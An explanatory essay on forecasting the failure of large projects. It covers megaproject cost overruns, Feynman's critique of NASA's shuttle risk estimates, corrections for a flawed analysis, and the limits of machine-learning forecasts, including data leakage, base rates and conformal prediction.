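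In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) accuse promoters of very large projects of misinforming parliaments, the public and the media to win approval. The errors in their examples all favored building. The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more to build and 140% more to finance than forecast, and its revenues were less than half the forecast. Denver's new airport cost nearly three times its estimate and had half the expected passengers in its opening year.

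Honest optimism could produce the same pattern, so such outcomes are weak evidence of deceit. A failure to learn is somewhat better evidence, since forecasters who want to be right should correct a persistent error. Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 34 missions and found that estimates of the necessary cost reserves had not improved in 20 years. But when NASA's inspector general examined the agency's overruns in 2012, he named four main causes, none of which requires anyone to lie: a culture of optimism, complex technology, unstable funding and a shortage of small projects on which managers could gain experience.

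Direct evidence has to come from internal documents or from people who took part, who have good reason to keep quiet. Flyvbjerg and colleagues obtained some of their data only through informal channels, from people they decline to name. This shows that some organizations withhold embarrassing figures, but it doesn't show what the estimators believed when they wrote those figures.

If the ministry began charging cities for half of any overrun, sponsors would have less to gain from a low estimate, and the old overrun rate would probably be too high for the next tunnel. Misreporting can also continue after approval, because the managers who write the monthly progress reports that a forecaster relies on may lose their jobs if they admit to a delay.

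### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker may respond to a fix by looking for another way in. Suppose intruders tried to enter a ministry's network 50 times last year, always with stolen passwords, and succeeded 10 times. The ministry then adds a second login check that would have stopped nine of those 10 intrusions. Based on last year's record, it can expect one successful intrusion next year. But the intruders may switch to a supplier's software, which nobody had attacked while passwords worked. If that route succeeds 15% of the time, 50 attempts will produce seven or eight intrusions on average.

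The ministry can hire testers to attack the supplier's software, and their results would be some evidence of how well it resists people of similar skill. The ministry still would not know how many real attackers will come or which route they will choose. A record without attacks would not prove that the defenses are unnecessary either, because the defenses may have kept attackers away.

Most hijackers before 2001 wanted to bargain, so airlines trained crews to cooperate with them, which helped the attackers of September 11 seize four planes. Airlines then installed reinforced cockpit doors that the crew can lock from inside. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Nobody could have used statistics on hijackings by passengers to estimate how often a pilot would do that.

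### The odds of losing a space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had escaped. The evening before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching because cold made the rings seal less well. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

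In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates by people at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

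The consulting firm J. H. Wiggins also estimated the risk in 1982, relying on engineering judgment. A year later, R. K. Weatherwax made more use of data and reached a far higher figure. Weeks before the launch, a federal safety panel disputed NASA's figure for the boosters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to calculate what the risk had been at earlier dates.

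| Who made the estimate | Event | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | Loss of the shuttle | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins, 1982 | Loss of the crew | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Federal safety panel | Failure of a booster | 1 in 1,000 |
| Working engineers | Loss of the shuttle | About 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | Loss of the crew | About 1 in 35 |
| Hamlin, in hindsight | Loss of the crew on the first flight | 1 in 12 |

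The boosters had a base rate. The launch range's safety official had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs, and perhaps slightly under 1 in 100 with special care. The shuttle had two boosters, so its risk from them was twice that of a single rocket. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

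The space shuttle's main engines had suffered some 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies odds of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers put the odds at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000.

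Managers also treated earlier successes as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on previous flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which rings had failed in tests. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

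Hajikazemi, Ekambaram and colleagues (2016), in *The Black Swan*, list *Challenger* among projects struck by extreme surprises, but argue that nearly all such failures build up from smaller ones that give early warning. The O-ring erosion was such a warning, so *Challenger* was not a case of radical uncertainty. But erosion had also appeared on flights that landed safely, and nobody understood the joint well enough to say how strong a warning it was.

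The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the accident. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100, a run of 24 safe flights had a probability of 79%, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the probability was almost 100%. The successes gave managers hardly any reason to prefer their own figure. After the loss on the next flight, the full record was nearly 800 times more probable at 1 in 100 than at 1 in 100,000. Someone who had been 99% sure of management's figure, and gave the other 1% to the engineers' figure, should then have been almost 90% sure of the engineers'.

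Hamlin's figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight may be too high. She found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and at 1 in 12 the shuttle would have had only about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights safely. Benjamin and colleagues estimate from the same analysis that just before the accident, the risk was about five times what a detailed study would have shown at the time. This suggests that honest and careful analysts would also have underestimated the risk, but by much less than management did.

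Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure, without claiming to know which was right. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or they may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He found a much better attitude among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software, where a separate group tested each program as a skeptical customer would.

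According to GAO's *Space Shuttle*, a report from the US government's audit office, the National Research Council later advised NASA to make more use of numerical risk assessment. That gave managers better figures, but the risk still depended on their decisions. By Hamlin's calculations, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. To comply with a regulation, NASA later stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. More foam then broke off and hit the shuttle, which raised the risk by about 80%. In 2003, a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*.

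### What if the analysis is wrong?

A calculated probability of an accident is correct only if the analysis behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues show how much this matters when the calculated probability is very small. If *X* is the accident and *A* means that the analysis is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of the accident if the analysis is sound, which is the figure an analyst reports. Suppose a model puts a dam's yearly chance of collapse at 1 in a million. Suppose also that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the chance of collapse is 1 in 100. The first term, for a sound model, is just under 1 in a million. The second, for a flawed model, is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possibility that the model is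 wrong.

The same arithmetic would have helped at NASA. Someone there might have been 90% sure that management's analysis was sound, but thought the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 50 if it was unsound. Their overall estimate should then have been about 1 in 500, which is 200 times management's figure.

Serious flaws are not rare even in published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The flaw may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In a 1954 American nuclear test, physicists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Small chances of error add up. One safety argument for a particle collider needed about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of disaster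 was below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed analysis can overstate a danger as easily as understate it, but a probability close to zero has almost no room to fall. Allowing for flaws can move a moderate probability either way, though usually not far. If a model gives a project a 30% chance of cancellation, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed makes practically no difference. Models of projects are probably flawed much more often than that. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, and the project has a 60% chance of cancellation if the model is flawed, the overall chance of cancellation rises to 36%.

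Ord and colleagues argue that a very small probability is easier to justify when a second, independent argument supports it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million. But full independence is hard to achieve when analysts have the same training and work from the same reports.

The two numbers added to the dam calculation are estimates in Knight's sense, because nobody has a record of similar dam models to calculate them from. Like Knight's manufacturer, anyone using the formula has to judge how far to trust an estimate, and they also have to judge how likely a collapse is if the model is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this second number should be for a collider. The total for the dam is 1.1 in a million if a flawed model means a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse, and about 101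 in a million if it means a 1 in 10 chance. The formula gives good reason to distrust "1 in a million", but it does not make 11 in a million a warranted probability.

Benjamin and colleagues try to improve the correction by estimating how much risk past analyses would have missed. For a new system with unfamiliar technology, heavy schedule pressure and managers who give safety no special priority, they suggest adding about four times the calculated risk, so a calculated 1 in 500 becomes 1 in 100. They would roughly double the calculated risk for an unhurried project with familiar technology, and add nothing for a system with at least 125 flights and a steady failure rate. These multipliers are better than a pure guess, but they come mainly from the shuttle and three families of rockets, and the researchers already knew how those had turned out.

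### Why insurers can cover human error

Human conduct can be very regular in large groups. Knight observed that a producer can predict the wants of many customers more accurately than each customer can predict his own. Insurers in his day already covered burglary, embezzlement and injuries to employees, so they could sometimes set a workable price even when losses came from deliberate wrongdoing. Thousands of burglars may adapt to better locks, but they do not all find the same new method at once.

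Insurers also work to keep the chances stable. According to The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, they inspect what they insure, for instance checking a building's alarms and sprinklers, and charge extra to offset adverse selection. If claims increase, they can raise their prices the following year, whereas a ministry that builds only one tunnel has no later tunnel for which to correct its estimate.

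Road deaths show that human error is regular, but only up to a point. About 36,000 people died on American roads in 2019 and about 39,000 in 2020. An insurer can cope with a change of that size, but if the deaths were independent events with an unchanged rate, the yearly total would typically vary by only about 200. The pandemic had changed how millions of people drove at the same time.

Large projects are more exposed to such shared causes because a few people make the important decisions. NASA's managers accepted eroded O-rings as safe for one flight after another, so those flights shared a possible cause of failure and could not be counted as independent cases.

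## How well have machine-learning models predicted project failure?

A base rate gives every project in a class the same probability of failure. A machine-learning model can use dozens of facts about each project, so it should forecast better if any of those facts distinguish the projects that will fail. Some evidence shows that models do forecast better once work is under way, but there is very little evidence that they do so at approval, when a ministry can still decide not to build.

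### How a model learns from past projects

Suppose a ministry has records of 1,000 finished projects. For each one, it lists the model's inputs, which are facts it knew at approval, such as the project's type, budget and planned duration. It also lists the label, which is the outcome it wants to predict, such as whether the project cost more than twice its budget. A program then searches 800 of the projects, the training data, for a rule that predicts the label from the inputs. The ministry applies the rule to the other 200, the test data, and compares the predictions with what happened.

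The test is necessary because a flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly by memorizing coincidences. If three late projects all happened to start in March, the model may treat a March start as a sign of delay. When projects are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. *Machine learning in project analytics* (Uddin, Ong and Lu, 2022) describes this as dividing the data into equal parts, training the model on all but one, testing it on the part left out, and repeating until each part has been left out once.

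A model's label determines what it can forecast. Uddin and colleagues tried their method on construction data with 44 inputs, from materials to labor and contracting, and used the frequency of cost overruns as the label. A model trained on that label predicts how often overruns occur, but it does not predict whether a particular project, such as a ministry's next tunnel, will have one.

### 116 alarms for 20 disasters

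Accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of performance when failures are rare, although it is the one people usually use. Among 1,000 projects with a 2% disaster rate, 20 end in disaster. A model that catches 90% of the disasters and wrongly flags 10% of the other projects is 90% accurate, which is lower than the 98% it would score by never predicting disaster.

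| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model flags 116 projects as likely failures, and 18 of them, about 16%, fail. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 projects correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. Predicting that no project will fail would be 98% accurate.

The alarms are still useful because they separate a group with a 16% chance of disaster from a much larger group with a chance of about 0.2%. If a review costs $200,000 per flagged project and averts one in six of the disasters, the ministry prevents three disasters for about $23 million, which is well worth it if each would have cost $50 million.

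The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common failure is. In the 2022 study of IT projects by Flyvbjerg and his co-workers, 10.6% of projects cost more than twice their budget. Among 1,000 projects with that failure rate, a model with the same error rates would raise about 185 alarms, and just over half would be correct.

Rare failures also make a model hard to test. If 2% of projects are disasters, a sample of 50 would contain one on average. Even with 20 disasters in the test data, a model that catches 18 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

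### Norwegian oil fields

When an oil company decides to develop a Norwegian field, it sends the authorities a production forecast, including a low figure that it gives production only a 10% chance of falling below. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022), one of the more careful tests of whether projects deliver the benefits forecast at approval, compared these forecasts with actual production for 71 fields. After four years of production, more than 40% of the fields had produced less than the low figure, even without counting start-up delays.

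The researchers then tested whether a model could identify those fields in advance. They used 16 inputs, including the size of the field, the depth of the water, the oil price and the complexity of the rock. They tried three algorithms with ten-fold cross-validation and measured the results by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A lower score is better. If 40% of fields fall short, a forecaster who gives every field a 40% chance scores 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24. All three algorithms scored higher than such a forecaster, so none showed skill beyond the base rate.

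Three other models predicted each field's production relative to its forecast. They always did worse than guessing the average.

The test gave the models information that nobody could have had at approval. At least four of the inputs, including the number of production wells, covered the first four years of production, and cross-validation let the models learn from later fields to predict earlier ones. When Nesvold and Bratvold examined each input separately, two ratings of reservoir quality seemed related to shortfalls, with results that luck alone would produce about 1% of the time. But anyone who examines 16 unrelated inputs has about a 15% chance of finding at least one such result, and the authorities had revised the ratings after production began.

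Seventy-one fields are too few to rule out modest predictive skill. The inputs also omitted the forecasters' competence and their incentives to be realistic, either of which might matter more than geology.

A forecast with no model of the individual field did much better than the companies' own. The researchers took the typical production curve of 19 abandoned fields and scaled it to the company's estimate of the new field's total oil yield. These forecasts were slightly too low on average, while the companies' were much too high. Their ranges were also far more realistic than the companies', though some of that improvement may have been built in, because the researchers had set the width of the ranges from past results. The production curve, however, came from fields that had mostly started producing in the 1970s and 1980s, well before the fields in the test.

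Natarajan (2022), in *Reference Class Forecasting and Machine Learning for Improved Offshore Oil and Gas*, found that overruns on offshore megaprojects have a fat tail. Natarajan calculated cost and time uplifts from a reference class of past projects, then used a model with facts about the particular project to forecast its most likely overrun. That order is sensible, but with a fat tail the most likely overrun can be far below the average one, as it is for IT projects. To show that it adds anything, the model would also have to forecast overruns on later projects more accurately than the uplifts do.

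A much larger dataset covers 4,294 public-private partnerships that European countries completed between 1992 and 2015. Owolabi compared several techniques on it and found that a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was effective at predicting delays. The sample is large enough for a model with many inputs. But a random forest that outperforms other algorithms may still be no more accurate than predicting the average delay for each project's type.

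### Hong Kong's red flags

Since October 2018, Hong Kong's government has used its Project Surveillance System to decide which current projects need attention, based on past spending on about 600 public works over 20 years. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from APM, a British association of project managers, explains how the system works.

The system compares the pace of a project's spending with that of similar past projects. It groups buildings by height (up to 150 meters, or taller) and other works by planned duration (less than six years, or longer). A project gets a red flag if its spending is below the 5th percentile or above the 95th, and an amber flag if it is between the 5th and 30th or the 70th and 95th. Department heads review the amber projects, and senior officials discuss the red ones at regular meetings.

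If current projects spend at the same pace as past ones, this rule will flag about 10% of them red and 50% amber, however well they are going. The flags therefore rank projects for attention and don't show that 60% of them are in trouble.

One project in APM's account had an approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion and a planned duration of three and a half years. After a year, it had used nearly 29% of its time and 1% of its money, and it received a red flag for spending too slowly. The system forecast a final cost of HK$5.1 billion, which was 28% above the HK$4.0 billion budget but 2% below the approved estimate, so the forecast was of an overrun only if the budget is the baseline.

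The system's developers say that red flags for overspending were right 69% of the time, compared with 3% for flags assigned at random. APM's wording could mean either that 69% of red flags were followed by serious overspending or that a red flag preceded 69% of cases of serious overspending. These two shares can differ widely, as in the example of 1,000 projects, where they are 16% and 90%. If 69% of red flags were right, they must have been about 70 times as common among projects that overspent as among the rest. That is possible for warnings given late in the work, when overspending has already begun, but it would be very surprising for warnings given at approval.

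The developers later trained a neural network to forecast final costs from a project's progress, its planned duration and the share of its budget already spent. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that developed the tool, reports in *AI in action* (2022) that the automated system was as accurate as the best human estimates. The reported error of 8% is for a whole portfolio, where overestimates and underestimates offset each other, so errors for single projects are probably larger.

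A simple rule might have predicted the portfolio's cost just as well. The Hong Kong Development Bureau's *Overview of Hong Kong construction cost and prevailing cost management measures* (2024) reports that the government settled the accounts of 534 projects over ten years. Their original estimates totaled about HK$172 billion, and they cost HK$153 billion. Oxford Global Projects had found that Hong Kong's projects typically come in 15% under budget. Subtracting 15% from the original estimates would have given HK$146 billion, within 5% of the actual total. The two sets of projects probably overlap, so this is not a fair test of the rule, but it does show that an error of 8% is weak evidence of a model's skill.

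The savings are even harder to attribute to the system. APM reports savings of nearly €1.5 billion a year across more than 500 projects since the tools came into use, but does not explain how the figure was calculated. The Hong Kong Development Bureau told legislators that it had saved more than HK$190 billion, and attributed this to scrutiny of project estimates before the legislature approved the money. Measuring what the warnings saved would require comparing similar projects with and without them. Even then, if officials intervene after a warning, the final cost no longer shows whether the warning was right, because the intervention may have changed that cost.

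Hong Kong's good cost record is also inconclusive, because generous reserves in its estimates probably explain part of it. The Hong Kong Development Bureau's *Follow-up action to meeting on 13 May 2025* (2025) cites a comparison that officials had commissioned from Flyvbjerg, which found that Hong Kong's public works cost about 0.9 times their original estimates, compared with 1.0 in Canada and the Netherlands, 1.2 in Sweden and Britain and 1.3 in Denmark. But Hong Kong's estimates include a reserve for contingencies and another for rising prices. Most of the Hong Kong roads discussed earlier cost more than estimates that excluded any reserve.

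Of about 550 projects that legislators approved over ten years, only 16 (3%) had needed more money by 2023. That share may rise, because legislators approved HK$970 billion of work in a period when the government settled accounts for only HK$172 billion.

The system's reference classes may also be too broad. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Recent Consultancy Projects* describes a review to develop spending patterns for different kinds of project and contract, and a separate pattern for hospitals. Without a separate pattern, the system might flag a hospital project as red just for spending at the usual pace for a hospital.

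### Half-finished buildings

Project managers used earned value analysis to forecast final costs long before machine learning. Suppose a tunnel has a budget of $100 million, and the contractor has spent $50 million on finished work that was budgeted at $40 million. If the remaining work overruns at the same rate, the tunnel will cost $125 million. Ian Heptinstall, commenting on APM's article, noted that Hong Kong's system uses much the same information as earned value analysis and asked how the two compared.

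Such forecasts become easier as the work proceeds. Suppose the contractor has finished work budgeted at $90 million but has spent $112 million on it. Even if the remaining work costs twice its $10 million budget, the total will be $132 million, only 6% more than the earned value forecast. A model's average error over the whole life of a project therefore combines difficult early forecasts with easy late ones.

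In *Automated machine learning pipeline for robust project cost and duration forecasting* (2025), Ottaviani, Ballesteros-Pérez and Narbaev compared 30 machine-learning techniques with earned value formulas on 50 real construction projects. They kept each project's records together when splitting the data, so they never tested a model on a project it was trained on. Their models forecast both cost and duration more accurately than the formulas.

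This is fairly good evidence of skill, because the formulas already use a project's own progress and are harder to beat than a base rate. But the test may overstate the models' accuracy for two reasons. Some of the best technique's lead will be due to luck, because it was the best of 30 tried on 50 projects. The researchers also estimated the figures between progress reports by drawing a straight line from one to the next, so the figures for a project 45% complete may depend partly on a report from when it was 50% complete.

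Most earlier studies of this kind had far less data. Ottaviani and colleagues list 26, and 14 of these report how many real projects they used. Twelve of those 14 used 15 projects or fewer, and three used one.

*Risk-Based Completion Cost Prediction Approach in Construction Projects Utilizing Machine Learning* (Turkyilmaz and Polat, 2025) used 119 data points, but they came from only 11 projects of one company. The study tried six algorithms to predict a project's final cost from its total risk score, which managers calculate by multiplying the probability of each listed risk by its impact and adding up the results. A polynomial, a simple curve, fitted best. The paper describes pairing the risk scores with the company's own estimates of final cost at the time, so a model could match those estimates closely and still repeat their mistakes.

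Gunarani, Rajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning-Driven Framework for Sector-Specific Construction Cost Overrun Prediction and Mitigation*, built models from 70 questionnaires in which engineers, contractors and owners rated possible causes of cost overruns. They used no project records, and held back 14 of the questionnaires for testing. Their random forest had an R² of 0.80. R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the average. In this study it shows that some of a person's opinions about overruns are related to others, not that the model can forecast what a project will cost.

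One algorithm scored exactly 0.0100 below the random forest, another exactly 0.0150 below and a third exactly 0.0200 below, both across all the questionnaires and within each of three sectors. Separately trained models would hardly ever differ by such regular amounts, so the scores need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

*Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari, 2025) models a project as a network that shows which tasks depend on each other and which share workers or equipment. It reports average errors 23% to 31% lower than those of standard methods in tests on computer-generated projects and established benchmark datasets. In the generated projects, the researchers' own program sets how delays spread from task to task, so a model can do well by learning rules that real delays may not follow.

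### Information from the future

A model can score well in a test because its inputs contain information that nobody would have when making the forecast, a problem researchers call data leakage. Gunarani and colleagues cite a study in which Hamdan and others predicted cost overruns in Jordan. The most important input, with a weight of about 41%, was variation orders, which are instructions to change the work after it has been agreed. This input can help a manager update a forecast halfway through a project, but at approval nobody knows how many variation orders there will be.

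An unsuitable label can have a similar effect. Gunarani and colleagues also cite a model with an R² of about 0.99, which is easy to reach if the label is the final cost instead of the percentage overrun. A model that repeats each project's budget as its prediction will score well, because a $500 million project nearly always costs more than a $5 million one, however badly both overrun.

Leakage can also come from how researchers divide the data. The price of building materials in Hong Kong rose steadily from 2014 to 2020 and then jumped between 2020 and 2022. If researchers assign projects to training and test data at random, a model can learn about the jump from some of the affected projects and use it to predict overruns in the others. A forecaster in 2019 could not have known about the jump. In a realistic test, researchers would train the model on projects that ended by 2019 and test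 it on projects approved after that.

A related problem arises when the data come from a single organization. Hsu, Dacre and Senyo (2021), in *Applied Algorithmic Machine Learning for Intelligent Project Prediction*, point out that projects in a portfolio often share teams and other characteristics. A model trained on nine projects by one team may predict the tenth well because its predictions reflect that team's habits. This is useful to an employer who keeps the team, but it is weak evidence that the model would predict other teams' projects well.

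Leakage is especially hard to avoid with language models, because they are trained on enormous amounts of text. A model asked in 2026 to assess the 2009 plan for Denmark's railway signals may have been trained on reports of how the project turned out, and these could influence its forecast even if the question omits the outcome. A sound test would use projects whose outcomes were still unknown when the model's training ended, and record its forecasts before the outcomes were known.

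Even a perfectly ordered test can leave out the worst failures. Earned value studies and Hong Kong's system both use models trained on completed projects. Suppose a ministry starts 1,000 projects, cancels 150, and completes 85 of the other 850 at more than twice their budget. The failure rate in the training data would be 10%, but the rate for all 1,000 projects, counting both cancellations and overruns, would be 23.5%. The model may also keep forecasting a final cost for a project that the ministry is about to abandon.

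### What a buyer should ask

Companies rarely publish enough detail for anyone to check for these problems. Wood, an engineering company, advertises a "30% boost in estimate accuracy" from digital tools and AI. That could mean the average error fell from 10% to 7%, or from 50% to 35%, and readers can't judge the claim without knowing which projects the company compared.

The British contractor Octavius (2024) describes a model that predicts whether its own projects will meet a financial target. It simplified the model to use the data that were easiest to collect, and acknowledges that this somewhat reduced the model's predictive skill. It also highlights the accuracy of the model's strongest predictions. A manager needs to know how many projects get a strong prediction, because a model that is right about five obvious cases in 100 may be no help with the other 95.

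Suppose a supplier's model gives a new hospital system a 40% chance of cancellation, when the base rate is 25%. The supplier should be able to show the ministry the model's earlier forecasts for similar projects, made before those projects began. The ministry can then calculate the Brier score of those forecasts and compare it with the score from giving every project a 25% chance.

So far, the evidence of skill is strongest for models that forecast the cost and duration of ordinary construction already under way. Hong Kong's system probably flags troubled projects better than chance, though the evidence comes from its developers. At approval, the Norwegian models' forecasts were no more accurate than the base rate, which was more accurate than the experts' forecasts. None of these studies shows that a model can predict which rare project will cost many times its budget or end in an accident.

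## Which limits on machine-learning forecasts does more data not remove?

Most studies of project failure had little data. A model trained on 100,000 projects would be much less likely to mistake coincidences for patterns. But its forecasts for a new project would still be based on old ones, limited to the outcomes somebody had listed, and drawn from records made before anyone acted on its forecasts. More records of the same kind would not ease these problems, although new kinds of information can ease some of them.

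### A guarantee for projects like the old ones

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, shows what past data can guarantee. It turns a model's single forecast into a range with a known chance of containing the outcome. Suppose a ministry has a model that forecasts the final cost of projects, and 99 finished projects that it did not use to train the model. It calculates the model's error on each project as a percentage of the forecast, then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 35%, the ministry forecasts that the next project will cost within 35% of the model's figure.

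The new project's error will make 100 errors in all. If it is equally likely to take any rank among them, there is a 90% chance that it ranks 90th or lower, and so is no larger than 35%. In general, to allow a miss rate of α with *n* finished projects, the ministry uses the error ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Then

P(the outcome falls within the range) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee holds for any model and any pattern of errors, including a fat tail. A bad model only makes the ranges wide. But the guarantee requires exchangeability, de Finetti's condition for learning from a record, which means that every order of the 100 projects must be equally probable. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) therefore points out that the usual description of the guarantee as "distribution-free" is not entirely true.

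Even when projects are exchangeable, the 90% coverage is an average over all of them. If 90 of every 100 projects are roads and 10 are IT systems, ranges that contain the cost of 85 roads and 5 IT systems meet the target but miss half of the IT systems. The guarantee also puts no limit on how far a cost can fall outside its range.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift, when the cases people use a model on differ from the cases it learned from. Suppose 80% of the old projects were small and 20% were large, and the model was off by more than 35% on 5% of the small ones and 30% of the large ones. Its miss rate was 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%, as intended. If the ministry now builds 20% small projects and 80% large ones, the miss rate rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%, or 25%. With records of 100,000 old projects, the ministry could estimate the 10% rate almost exactly, but the miss rate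 on the new projects would still be 25%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes but projects with the same inputs still turn out as before. The ministry divides each type's share of the new projects by its share of the old ones, which gives a weight of 0.25 for small projects and 4 for large ones. It then finds the error size that 90% of the weighted record falls within, and uses it to set a wider range that fits the new mix. It can do this at approval because it already knows the new projects' sizes.

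Other methods handle other kinds of change, but they ask more of the forecaster or promise her less.

| What has changed | What the forecaster must supply | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs, or only the mix of outcomes | How common each kind is now compared with before | Full coverage |
| Inputs and outcomes together | A class of possible changes, chosen in advance | Coverage for changes in that class |
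| Anything, up to a certain size | A limit on the size of the change | Full coverage with wider ranges |
| Gradual drift | More weight on recent projects | A smaller loss of coverage |
| Anything at all | A long series of forecasts and results | Coverage on average over the series |

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a forecaster can estimate the weights mainly when only the inputs or only the outcomes change. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows both to change, within a class of changes chosen beforehand. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) can handle any change in the mix of inputs without advance information about it, but its coverage is then no longer exact. For drift, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives some projects more weight than others and loses much less coverage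 than the standard method.

A limit on the size of the change is easy to use once someone has set it. If at most 5% of new projects are of an unfamiliar kind, a range that covers 95% of the familiar ones covers at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of all new projects. But we cannot tell from the old projects whether 5% is the right limit. Choosing it requires a judgment about how the future will differ from the past, much like the estimate Knight's manufacturer had to make.

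Some changes do not show up in the inputs. If a new procurement law makes large projects overrun more often, the plans for those projects may look the same as before. The ministry will find out only when the projects finish, perhaps ten years later.

For arbitrary and unknown shifts, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a weaker guarantee by Gibbs and Candès that the ranges will contain the right share of outcomes on average over a long series. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, show that uninformative forecasts can meet this kind of guarantee. For example, a forecaster who has to name cost limits that 90% of projects will stay below can name an impossibly high figure for nine projects and zero for the tenth, and be right 90% of the time without looking at any of them. Methods that adjust a real model's ranges can do much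 better, but the guarantee alone does not show that they do.

### Failures that are not on the list

A model that sorts projects into outcomes usually calculates a score for each outcome and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(outcome *k*) = e^(score of *k*) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all listed outcomes).

Suppose the outcomes are "on time", "late" and "canceled", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The three probabilities add up to 100% for every project, so the model gives no probability to any other outcome, such as a system opening on time and then being banned by a court for breaching privacy law.

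A reader also cannot tell from the probabilities that a project is strange. A project that fits none of the outcomes well might score −8, −9 and −10, and its probabilities would again be 67%, 24% and 9%, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Adding an "other" category helps a little. If 6 of 120 past projects ended in a way that nobody had listed at approval, the category might get a probability of 5%, but that figure does not show what the unlisted outcome will be or how much it will cost.

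Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that the whole field has this weakness. Machine learning mostly assumes a closed world, in which the cases a model handles in use come from the same distribution as its training cases. Lehman and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean roughly unknown unknowns, which is closer to radical uncertainty than to the manufacturer's problem.

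One example from the literature is a program that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. If a new species has measurements close to those of edible ones, the program will probably classify it as safe. A sensible person would leave it alone, because it is unfamiliar and a mistake could be fatal. A model of construction costs could make a similar error by treating a fusion plant as an ordinary power station with a similar budget and schedule.

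Several techniques are meant to relax the closed-world assumption. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, but a researcher still has to choose the range of tasks. Open-set recognition flags cases that fit none of the known categories. That would be useful to a ministry, but as Lehman and colleagues note, it doesn't specify how to respond to those cases.

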